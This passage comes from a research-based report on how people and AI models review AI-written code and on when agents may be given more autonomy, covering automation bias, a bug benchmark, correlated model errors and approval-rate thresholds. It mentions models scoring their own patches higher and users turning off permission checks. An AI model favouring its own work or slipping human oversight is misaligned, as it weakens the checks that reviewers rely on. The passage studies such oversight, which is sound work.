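The awareness measure comes closer to testing whether reviewers find errors, because it included cases where people followed wrong advice or missed a problem that the automation hadn't flagged. Five of the 11 experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no difference, and two found more. The meta-analysis is a good reason to keep engineers involved in decisions if they may have to take over, but it is weaker evidence that they will miss errors in finished work.

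### Expert developers who start from an AI's review

In a more direct test, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) planted 48 faults in 12 small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, and had 29 developers review the programs. The developers had all worked professionally and had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience.

The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions. In the first, the developers worked without AI. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this review themselves but presented it as an AI's, to imitate a much better tool than existed at the time.

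| Average per review, except the last row | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they started from | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues they added themselves | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Total issues they reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With ChatGPT's help, developers reported about four more issues per review, mostly minor ones, but they caught no more of the planted faults. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6.

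ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. If developers had searched as thoroughly as they did without AI, and if their chance of finding a fault had been unrelated to ChatGPT's, the two together would have found about 71%:

**1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.71**

They found only 50%. Overlap may explain part of the shortfall, since a fault that is easy for ChatGPT to find may also be easy for a person. Tufano and colleagues also attribute it to where the developers looked. Those who started from a list commented mostly on the lines it pointed to, while those who started without one looked in more varied places. Together, the unaided reviews covered 484 different lines of code, and the ChatGPT reviews covered 371.

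The AI reviews didn't save time either. Even developers with the complete list took about as long as those without AI, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. AI also didn't make them more confident in their reviews.

The issues counted as serious were the planted ones, and most of these made the code harder to maintain, for instance by duplicating part of it. Only 22% of those in the Java programs and 36% of those in the Python programs made the program behave wrongly. The experiment was also small, and its margin of error is wide enough that ChatGPT's help could have roughly halved the odds of finding a planted issue, or doubled them. For both reasons, the result needs some qualification when it is summarised, as it often is, as "more minor issues, no more serious ones".

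Current models also find more bugs than GPT-4 did. For example, ChatGPT missed a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16, and a newer model might well catch it. Developers kept nearly everything on the complete review's list, which suggests that they would benefit from a better tool. But every planted fault on that list was real, so the condition doesn't show whether they would have rejected a convincing false one.

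### Whether reviewers look harder at AI code

Engineers may review code more carefully when they know an AI wrote it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026). They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations who reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. In two of the files, a label attributed certain parts to a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the prompt it had supposedly received.

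In fact, people had written all the code before ChatGPT existed. Each part had the label for some participants but not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

Participants spent more time looking at the labelled parts, up to 60% more for complex code, but their eyes moved in steps of similar length across both labelled and unlabelled code. Shorter steps suggest closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label made participants slower but not more thorough. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria, and the other 12 said they paid more attention to things like logical correctness in the labelled code.

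Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but didn't count how many the participants found. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. However, those people may have looked longer because they had already noticed a fault. Khojah and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that a label changes behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a label makes people more likely to find faults.

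In another experiment that Khojah and colleagues cite, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when changes were labelled as machine-generated. This can misdirect their attention, because the tests offer little reassurance if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists a study by Huang and colleagues that also assigned human and machine labels to code. The study used eye tracking and brain imaging with 37 students, but the code came from an automatic repair tool that predates language models. Reviewers' expectations of AI have changed a lot since then.

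### Security flaws and false confidence

Reviewers also have to look for security flaws, which ordinary tests tend to miss. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2025 study of code that Copilot and similar tools wrote for real GitHub projects. In that study, 29.5% of the Python samples had security weaknesses, of 43 kinds. The figure covers AI-written code that people accepted, however they checked it.

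The same paper summarises a 2023 experiment in which developers who used an AI assistant introduced more security bugs than those who didn't, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The finding about the number of bugs is out of date, because the assistants of that time were much weaker. The developers were also writing code with AI rather than reviewing a colleague's change, although they had to judge the AI's output before using it.

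People may still be overconfident with newer models, because the false confidence is in how they judge their own work. A manager can't treat a reviewer's stated confidence as the probability that she will find an error. If she says she is 95% sure that a change is secure, the team still needs to know what share of the changes she was that sure about later turned out to be flawed.

### What a high approval rate shows

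Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or edit a file. Users who approve nearly every request may still read them, though some probably don't. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study often accepted all of an agent's edits with one click.

But a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. If an agent made 1,000 requests and 20 of them would do harm, a user who rejected only those 20 would still approve 98% of the requests.

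| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 12 of 980 | 29 of 980 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The careful user catches 90% of the harmful requests and the careless user catches only 5%, yet they have the same approval rate. Both users also reject a few harmless requests, the careful one because she wants the work done differently and the careless one because the questions annoy her.

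An approval rate becomes informative once the team knows how many requests were bad. Nobody can catch more bad requests than she rejects, which sets an upper limit:

**detection probability ≤ share of requests rejected ÷ share of requests that are bad**

A user who rejected 3% of all requests caught at most 15% of the bad ones if 20% of the requests were bad. If only 2% were bad, she may have caught them all.

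Field data on code suggestions have a similar limitation. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analyses large-scale industrial data and finds that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects that had accepted more suggestions before. This could be because developers got used to accepting suggestions, or because the tool suited their work and gave them better ones.

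Anthropic's figures for human involvement in agents' actions likewise don't show whether people read what they approved. To find out, a team could have an agent occasionally request something plainly wrong, such as permission to delete a folder unrelated to the task, and block the action whatever the user answers. The share of these requests that users reject would be a direct estimate of their detection probability, at least for obvious errors.

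### Remedies and how well anyone has tested them

Companies that want reviewers to catch more errors have little tested advice to follow. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) says that developers and organisations lack evidence-based strategies for making good decisions with AI. Several measures have some support, but much of it is indirect or comes from older forms of review.

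**Reviewing before seeing the AI's comments.** Tufano and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. In the car example, a colleague would read the change to the braking code and write down her concerns before opening the AI's list. She would search the whole change, and the AI could still add what she had missed. The experiment didn't test this order, so the 71% calculated above is only a hopeful estimate.

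Adding an AI review would also take time, because the reviewer has to go through the AI's extra comments at the end. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human reviewers' comments on 179 pull requests with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT raised many issues that the humans hadn't, and about 40% of these were meaningful. A reviewer would therefore have to read ten such comments to find about four worth acting on. That much reading seems acceptable for braking software but excessive for log messages.

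**Smaller changes.** Yang and colleagues cite large studies in which bigger changes drew a lower proportion of useful comments. This fits the common advice to split a large change into parts. But the finding is a correlation, and large changes may also be harder in other ways, so the parts of a difficult change may still be difficult to review. Splitting a change might even make it harder to see an error that depends on how two parts interact.

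**Required explanations.** Lack of context is a long-standing problem in code review. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) note that reviewers often don't know the reasons for a change, and that understanding the change is their main challenge. This may be why Newman and colleagues' respondents valued explanations from code authors.

The original prompt is probably more useful to a reviewer than an explanation from the agent, because it records what a person asked for. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompts, either as a requirement to check the code against or as documentation. If the engineer writes "below 12" without a unit, a reviewer who sees the prompt may notice the ambiguity. Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether participants who used the prompts found more faults.

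**Checklists and formal inspection.** In 1976, Michael Fagan introduced a strict form of code review at IBM. Reviewers had fixed roles, prepared individually, went through the code together with a written checklist, and confirmed that the author had fixed every fault. According to Kamalı and colleagues, Fagan reported that such inspections could find most errors before testing began, and up to 80% in some cases.

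That is well above the 50% in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures come from different programs, faults and decades. It is also unclear how much the checklist contributed, because Fagan introduced it together with everything else. Votta later found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone before the meeting, and Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in detection between reviews with and without a meeting. A team could therefore try the preparation and the checklist without the meeting. For AI-written code, the checklist might include checking whether the same agent wrote the tests and whether every number has the right unit.

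Instructions don't prevent automation bias, but seeing the machine make mistakes may help. Onnasch and colleagues cite an experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which exposing people to automation failures during training changed how they worked with the system. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training. A software team could do something similar by having new reviewers check a mix of old AI-written changes, some sound and some that turned out to be faulty.

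Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that code with more participation in review has fewer defects after release. If one reviewer finds half of the errors, two who search independently would find three quarters. The second reviewer adds less if both start from the same AI review, since it would draw them to the same lines. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer who has seen the AI's review isn't a fully independent check.

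In the experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer errors when corrections took effort. A review tool could therefore let reviewers reject a change with one click and explain why only if the author asks. This would annoy authors, and nobody seems to have tested it in code review, but it would be easy to try.

### How far the results carry over to code and design

A code reviewer has several advantages over a control-room operator. A pull request can wait, so she can stop, run the program or ask a colleague. The half-hour limit on attention applies to watching a display where almost nothing happens, whereas she has something to work out on every line of code.

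The two situations look more alike over a longer period. At Meta, about two changes in a thousand cause an outage. A reviewer there who read 20 typical changes a week would see one of these about every six months, and she would learn from the rest that changes are safe. She would also have small mistakes to correct, which might keep her alert or might convince her that she is catching what matters.

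The findings may also apply to experts, although most participants in the 18 automation experiments were students. The three experiments with experts didn't show a different trade-off, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and non-experts.

More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that their parts don't reveal. They prefer to study real work and draw principles from it. By this argument, a team shouldn't use a correlation such as −0.34, or the 50% from Tufano and colleagues' small programs, as its own detection probability in the expected loss formula.

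A machine's output seems likely to narrow people's search in many kinds of review, since it did so in two different tasks with different tools. In aviation, people overlooked problems that a machine hadn't flagged. In code review, developers who started from an AI's list looked mainly at the places it identified. The size of the effect is less safe to generalize than its direction.

None of these experiments had engineers check a drawing or a load calculation. In structural engineering, the closest equivalent to reviewing before seeing the AI's comments would be making a rough estimate before opening the AI's calculation. If an engineer expects a beam to carry about 40 kilonewtons and the AI's figure is 400, she has a reason to look for the mistake. If she reads the AI's figure first, she may find reasons to accept it. Many engineers already compare software results with a simpler calculation,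 so a firm would mainly need to have them do the simpler calculation first.

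## Whether automated review can replace the human reviewer

Human reviewers are short of time, and they miss many errors even when they read carefully. An AI reviewer can read every change as soon as it arrives, and a few companies have already replaced human review with agents and automated tests. The risk depends on how many errors the AI reviewer finds, and on whether it misses the same ones as the AI that wrote the code.

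### A benchmark built from confirmed bugs

Most earlier benchmarks compared an AI's comments with those that human reviewers had made on the same change, so the AI lost marks for a correct comment that no reviewer had made. Yang and colleagues instead tested whether agents could find bugs that people had confirmed and fixed.

Yang and colleagues took these bugs from popular open-source projects on GitHub. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug and the author had fixed it before the merge. In the other half, the bug had escaped review, and someone reported and fixed it later. The researchers traced each escaped bug to the pull request that had last touched the faulty lines. A harmless tidy-up can also touch a faulty line, so they had a language model remove such cases. The benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large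 private repositories at one company. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real faults that a reviewer could have found with the information available.

For each task, the agent received the project as it stood before the change, the change itself, and its title and description. Nobody told it that there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity. Three language models from different developers then voted on whether any finding described the known bug, and their votes agreed almost perfectly with human scores on a sample of 40. The main score counts only the first five findings, since developers may not read a longer list.

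| Share of open-source bugs found in the first five findings | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs that humans caught before the merge | 59.1% | 65.6% | 79.6% |
| Bugs that humans found only afterwards | 36.4% | 49.0% | 64.2% |
| Average | 47.7% | 57.3% | 71.9% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best of the ten models tested, and it is only about five months newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Each of its reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. With ten findings instead of five, its average rises to about 77%.

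The strongest argument for automated review is that the agent would have pointed out 64.2% of these bugs before the merge, even though the original reviewers had missed all of them.

The agents did much worse on the private repositories. Yang and colleagues report a drop of "up to 25.5%" without saying whether they mean percentage points. They probably do, because the other differences they write this way match the percentage-point gaps in their tables. If the best agent had the largest drop, it found about 46% of the private bugs, or about 54% if the drop was relative.

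One possible reason for the drop is that the models had seen some of the open-source projects, including later fixes, during training. They can't have seen the private code. A company with private code should therefore test a review agent on its own past bugs before relying on the 71.9% figure.

### Which bugs agents miss

Another reason is that the private bugs were harder to see. In the open-source tasks, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 22.8% in the private ones. To find the others, a reviewer had to know something about the rest of the project or run the program. Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about a fifth of the drop.

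Across all the models, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when it wasn't. An agent that finds half of the bugs that aren't visible there would find about 72% of otherwise similar bugs that are.

Large changes and changes that mixed several kinds of file lowered the odds. The odds were about half as high when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because agents mainly check whether the fix works and miss what else it breaks. The fix for the car's jolt is this kind of change.

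Six of the strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of their reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Agents spent about three quarters of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code.

In a few cases the models accepted a false description. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a faulty condition didn't match the behaviour described in both a comment and the change's description, but every model approved it. A reviewing agent might likewise accept another agent's description that "friction brakes take over below 12 km/h" when the code uses metres per second.

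Human reviewers were better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and faults that make a program unreliable. This suggests that a team using only one of them would miss some problems the other would catch.

### What the benchmark leaves out

CRBugBench contains only bugs that somebody eventually found. The best agent did worse on bugs that reviewers missed than on bugs they caught, so it may do even worse on bugs that nobody has found.

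The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Each task has one known bug, and the best agent wrote about six findings per review, so roughly five of the six were about something else. Some may have been real bugs, but Yang and colleagues didn't check.

The extra findings are more of a burden in ordinary work, where most changes contain no serious bug. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a bug and the agent writes six findings on every change. It produces 6,000 findings and catches about 36 of the bugs. At one minute per finding, a person would need 100 hours to read all the findings.

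*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models flag errors in correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. If no person reads the review findings, the agent that wrote the code has to decide which ones to act on, and a false alarm may lead it to change code that was already right.

CRBugBench also doesn't test whether a change is fit for its purpose. An agent might confirm that the friction brakes take over at 12 km/h, as the engineer asked, even though the driver still feels a jolt. Kamalı and colleagues describe how teams that automated their basic checks in the 2000s and 2010s still relied on people to judge the design and whether a change met its requirements. Language models can now comment on both, but the benchmark doesn't show how well they do it.

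### How much a second reviewer adds

A human and an AI reviewer together find more errors than either alone, unless they miss the same ones. Suppose the agent misses 28% of errors, as the best one in CRBugBench did, and a human misses 50%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 14%:

**0.28 × 0.50 = 0.14**

If the human misses every error that the agent misses, the two together miss 28% of errors. In the earlier example of 200 generated changes with 20 errors, about 3 to 6 errors would get past both reviewers. Dropping the human could therefore double the number of missed errors or make no difference.

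A more general version of the calculation allows for any amount of overlap:

**share both miss = share the agent misses × share of those errors that the human also misses**

To estimate the second factor, a team has to measure how often its human reviewers catch errors that the agent missed. Their success rate on all errors would be misleading if the agent misses only the hard ones.

CRBugBench provides a rough example of how many bugs human and automated review miss together. Humans had caught half of its bugs before the merge, and the best agent found 64.2% of the other half, so together they missed 17.9%. They would have missed about 14% if the agent's misses were unrelated to the humans', but the agent was more likely to miss bugs that humans had also missed. However, Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of caught and escaped bugs, so the human rate of 50% doesn't measure how good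 reviewers are.

They conclude that agents should work without human supervision only on narrow changes with minor consequences, and that a human should make the final decision on the rest.

### When the same model writes and reviews

If a team drops human review, one AI checks another's work, and both often use the same model. A reviewer has to catch the errors that the author missed. A model that reads "below 12" as metres per second when writing code may well read it the same way when reviewing that code.

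Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides each result. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a missile-defence program, each written by a different programmer, and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

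Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs shared one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program must find the smallest circle that contains all three. These programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Agents from different developers made this mistake in different programming languages.

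Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models attempted 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent, but only 27% when one model wrote all three. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so telling a model to "act as a sceptical reviewer" may not make its errors much more independent.

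Even a better model may make the same mistakes as the model whose work it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong answers to choose from, they would pick the same one a third of the time by chance, but they did so much more often. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

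These three studies concern models that answer questions or write programs, and a model might still notice, when reviewing, a mistake it would have made itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and 150 errors were then planted in them. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

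But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The mixed pair also missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if the two reviewers' misses were independent. On code alone, the original model scored higher than any other reviewer on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms. Song used a program to match the findings to the planted errors and didn't check the matches by hand, so small differences may not mean much.

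In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming contest problems, then had each model review and correct both sets of solutions without running the code.

| Author of the solutions | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
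| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's mistakes than GPT-5.5 itself did, but GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's mistakes than Claude did. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's correct solutions, so its review left Claude's work worse. Ten wrong solutions are too few to measure overlap, but the experiment shows how much harm an AI reviewer can do when its corrections are applied without another check.

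Yang and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing models. They had an agent merge three separate reviews of each open-source change into one. The merged review found 60.8% of the bugs when all three reviews came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 59.8% when they came from three different models.

A model may also favour its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that a model gives a patch a higher score for correctness when the patch is presented as its own than when the same patch is presented as another model's. *Style, Not Self* (2026) finds that when the author is hidden, much of the apparent preference is for well-documented code, whoever wrote it. It found no significant preference once all the code had the same style. A team can therefore reduce favouritism by starting the review in a new session and hiding the author, but this won't correct a misunderstanding that both sessions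 share.

A second model seems worth trying, but a team should choose it for how well it reviews rather than just because it is different. The team should also give the reviewer information that doesn't come from the author.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that without an outside specification, an AI reviewer is only comparing the code with itself. In one small test, Zietsman swapped two figures in a function that calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel, so that jets received 45 minutes' worth instead of 30. Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed the error in all five attempts, while Google's Gemini found it every time. All four tools tested consistently missed code that broke a rule about medical diagnosis codes. Zietsman chose bugs that depended on obscure rules, so these results provide little evidence of how often such errors occur, but they show why a different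 model can help with one gap in knowledge and not another.

### What tests, static analysis and proofs can guarantee

Automatic checks that don't rely on a model's judgement can avoid some of this overlap. What a team can conclude when the code passes depends on the check.

| Check | What a pass means | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gave the expected results for the inputs that the tests tried | Other inputs, or the expected results themselves |
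| Static analysis | The tool found none of the faults it looks for; some tools can guarantee that certain faults are absent | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Formal proof | The program meets a mathematical specification for every input the proof covers | The specification, or the proof's assumptions about hardware and sensors |
| AI review | The model reported no error | Anything the model missed |

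Tests lose much of their value if an AI derives them from the code they are supposed to check. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which generating tests from faulty code reduced the share of faults the tests found from 25% to about 14%. The tests had treated the faulty behaviour as correct.

When an AI-written test is wrong, the mistake is usually in the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had written from descriptions of programs. In roughly 80% or more of them, the input was fine but the expected output was wrong. A reviewer with little time should therefore check the expected outputs first.

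Hiding the code from the AI that writes the tests may also help. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models worked out expected results from written requirements alone. Their answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the software's actual behaviour. The study covered only ten bugs, but the method takes little extra work. One agent could write the braking tests from the requirement before another writes the code, and the engineer could check the speeds and units.

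Static analysis can find faults such as a division by zero on a code path that no test covers. Kamalı and colleagues report that developers at Google resolved more than 1,000 problems that the static analysis tool FindBugs had flagged. A team can leave this kind of search to a machine, though static analysis would not catch the wrong braking threshold.

A formal proof can cover far more cases than tests. For the car, it could establish that the software requests friction braking at every speed below 12 km/h, regardless of previous commands. An AI can write the proof, because a separate program checks each logical step and rejects any that are invalid. The team has to trust that checker, but not the AI. For properties that engineers can state precisely, a proof can therefore replace a reviewer's search for violations in the code.

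Someone still has to state the right property to prove. If the specification wrongly gives 12 metres per second as the threshold, the proof will only confirm that the code uses that number. The car could also brake at the wrong moment if its speed sensor is faulty and the proof assumes it is accurate. To prove that the car brakes smoothly, someone would also have to set a limit, for example on how quickly the deceleration may change, and drivers would have to confirm that braking within that limit feels right.

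Ron and colleagues found a subtler example in the missile-defence program. Its specification allowed two ways of calculating an angle, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers when the program rounds its numbers. Some programs failed because they used a different method from the reference program, though a proof of either method would have been valid.

A human reviewer can therefore spend less time on the code if she spends some of the saved time on the specification. It takes her a minute to read "below 12 km/h" and consider whether 12 is right, and no later check would catch a wrong number. Similarly, if two separate programs calculate a bridge's stresses from the same wrong traffic load, their results will agree, and an engineer who checks only the arithmetic will approve them.

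## What record justifies raising or lowering a task's level

Suppose an agent has been changing the car's software for three months. An engineer has reviewed every change, nobody has found a serious fault, and the team wants to stop reviewing some changes. Whether three clean months are enough depends on how many changes the agent made, how closely people checked them, and how much harm the next error could do.

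### Published rules

Kang's rule for banks sorts tasks into three oversight tiers and sets conditions for moving a task between them. Other schemes have similar conditions. The unsigned guide *Automation Levels L0-L3* starts the AI in shadow mode, where engineers compare its output with their own work but don't use it. They enable its suggestions once its output agrees with their work more than 70% of the time. The AI starts doing whole pieces of work after people have accepted 90% of its suggestions, and does them routinely once people accept more than 80% of those pieces.

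The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes similar thresholds in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026). *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine human and AI work, counts work cycles, such as two-week sprints. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) counts how often people had to correct the AI.

The table compares what each scheme requires before people stop approving the work in advance.

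| Scheme | Record required | What reverses the step |
|---|---|---|
| Kang | At least 20 clean deployments in a row, no anomalies, under 5% rejected, approval by compliance staff | An anomaly, a security incident, a wider task, new regulation or a new link to a strategic function |
| *Automation Levels L0-L3* | 99% accuracy, with automatic checks and monitoring in place | Human review resumes when monitored figures trigger it |
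| Cloud Security Alliance | Four weeks with over 95% of recommendations accepted, plus security tests and managers' approval | A significant incident, for agents at the highest level |
| *HAIF* | Five cycles with an error rate below a set limit and no critical errors | A critical error, two cycles above the limit, or too little time for checking |
| Weber and Taneja | A correction rate that is low and has fallen, plus a person's authorisation | A correction rate above a set limit, or work too unlike what the AI has done before |

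None of these schemes tests its thresholds against how agents performed after passing them. *HAIF* calls its numbers estimates that still need calibration. Weber and Taneja's formula requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, so an agent that needed no corrections then can't advance.

### What 20 clean runs can rule out

If an agent fails on a share *p* of its changes, the chance that *n* changes in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

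**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

An agent that fails on 13.9% of changes, or almost one in seven, would still produce 20 clean changes in a row 5% of the time. The true failure rate may well be far lower, but 20 clean changes are too few to establish that.

| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one run fails, the team needs 473 runs instead of 299 to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

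Waiting for a clean run weakens the evidence further. If each failure only restarts the count, an agent that fails 10% of the time will reach 20 clean deployments in a row after about 72 attempts on average. Kang's ban on anomalies prevents this only if it also covers the period before the clean run began.

Rules that count weeks don't guarantee a minimum number of recommendations, because four weeks might contain 10,000 or only ten. Even if all ten succeed, a failure rate as high as 26% remains plausible.

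These limits may be too pessimistic, because a team rarely starts with no information. It may know how the same model performed on benchmarks or at other companies. Those results can justify a shorter trial for similar work, but the team has to judge how similar the work is.

Large software companies can also collect long records quickly. Meta's automatic review system has merged hundreds of thousands of changes, enough to measure quite rare failures. An engineering firm that produces 40 load calculations a year would need more than seven years to complete 299 of them.

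### Why a real record proves less

The formula assumes that each task succeeds or fails independently, that future tasks resemble past ones, that the model stays the same, and that someone would notice a failure. In practice, all four assumptions are often false.

An agent that misreads a unit may repeat the mistake in every change that uses that unit. If 20 changes come in groups of four that succeed or fail together, the team has only five independent results. Even if all 20 succeed, failure rates of up to 45% remain plausible.

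The tasks may also get harder. A cautious team gives an agent easy work first, so its early record is weak evidence of how it will handle difficult work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, widens an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, and carries no evidence over to another class. Under this rule, 1,000 error-free changes to log messages would not be evidence that the agent can safely change the braking code. Changing a log message doesn't test whether the agent understands braking, though the rule seems strict given that both tasks involve reading the same code.

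Model updates are harder to avoid. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the best review agent found about 50% more bugs than a version five months older. A change that large, even for the better, makes one version's record a poor guide to the next. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore doesn't assume that an observation still applies just because it was valid at the time.

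Finally, a deployment can look clean because nobody noticed the fault. If the team notices only half of all failures, a failure rate as high as about 28% is still plausible after 20 runs that looked clean, twice the original figure.

### Acceptance rates measure agreement

An acceptance rate measures how often a person agreed with the AI, so it can rise because the reviewer has become less careful.

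Suppose 10% of an agent's recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors, and rejects nothing else, accepts 92% of the recommendations, which is below the Cloud Security Alliance's 95% threshold for letting the agent act without her. If she later tires of the task and catches only 20% of the errors, she accepts 98%, and the agent qualifies even though its work has not improved.

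The Cloud Security Alliance describes its 95% threshold as an acceptance rate in one place and as accuracy in another. In its example, a healthcare IT team approved more than 95% of an agent's recommendations without changes, but the Alliance doesn't report how many of those recommendations were right.

Kang's limit on rejections has the same weakness. Kang suggests spotting tired reviewers by tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change the work. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend occasionally testing reviewers with planted errors.

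Results that the team can observe are better evidence than approvals. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which proposes agents for running computer networks, bases promotion partly on the share of incidents an agent resolves correctly without human help. Engineers can check whether a network works again, but the repair may have caused a problem that appears later.

### How people extend autonomy in practice

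Many users give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new Claude Code users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Users who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent, which would leave more trusting users in the experienced group.

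Some users raise the level through their settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The level therefore seems to depend more on who is using the agent than on the kind of work. However, the activities don't closely match how serious an error would be, since testing includes both log messages and brakes.

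Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without a close look. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems did too, for six of seven kinds of action. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have little record on which to base a change of level. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't random.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts its autonomy to the user's feedback. This may reduce frustration, but a user's preferences don't show how often the agent makes errors. A user who finds questions annoying could get fewer of them even if the agent's work is poor, so the method suits tasks where an error does little harm.

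### Better evidence

A team can estimate an agent's real error rate by auditing a random sample of its work. The sample has to include changes that reviewers approved without comment, and the auditor shouldn't know what the first reviewer decided. *HAIF* suggests starting with 20% of the output when a team has no earlier data. But the number of changes audited matters more than the percentage, because 20% of 50 changes is only ten.

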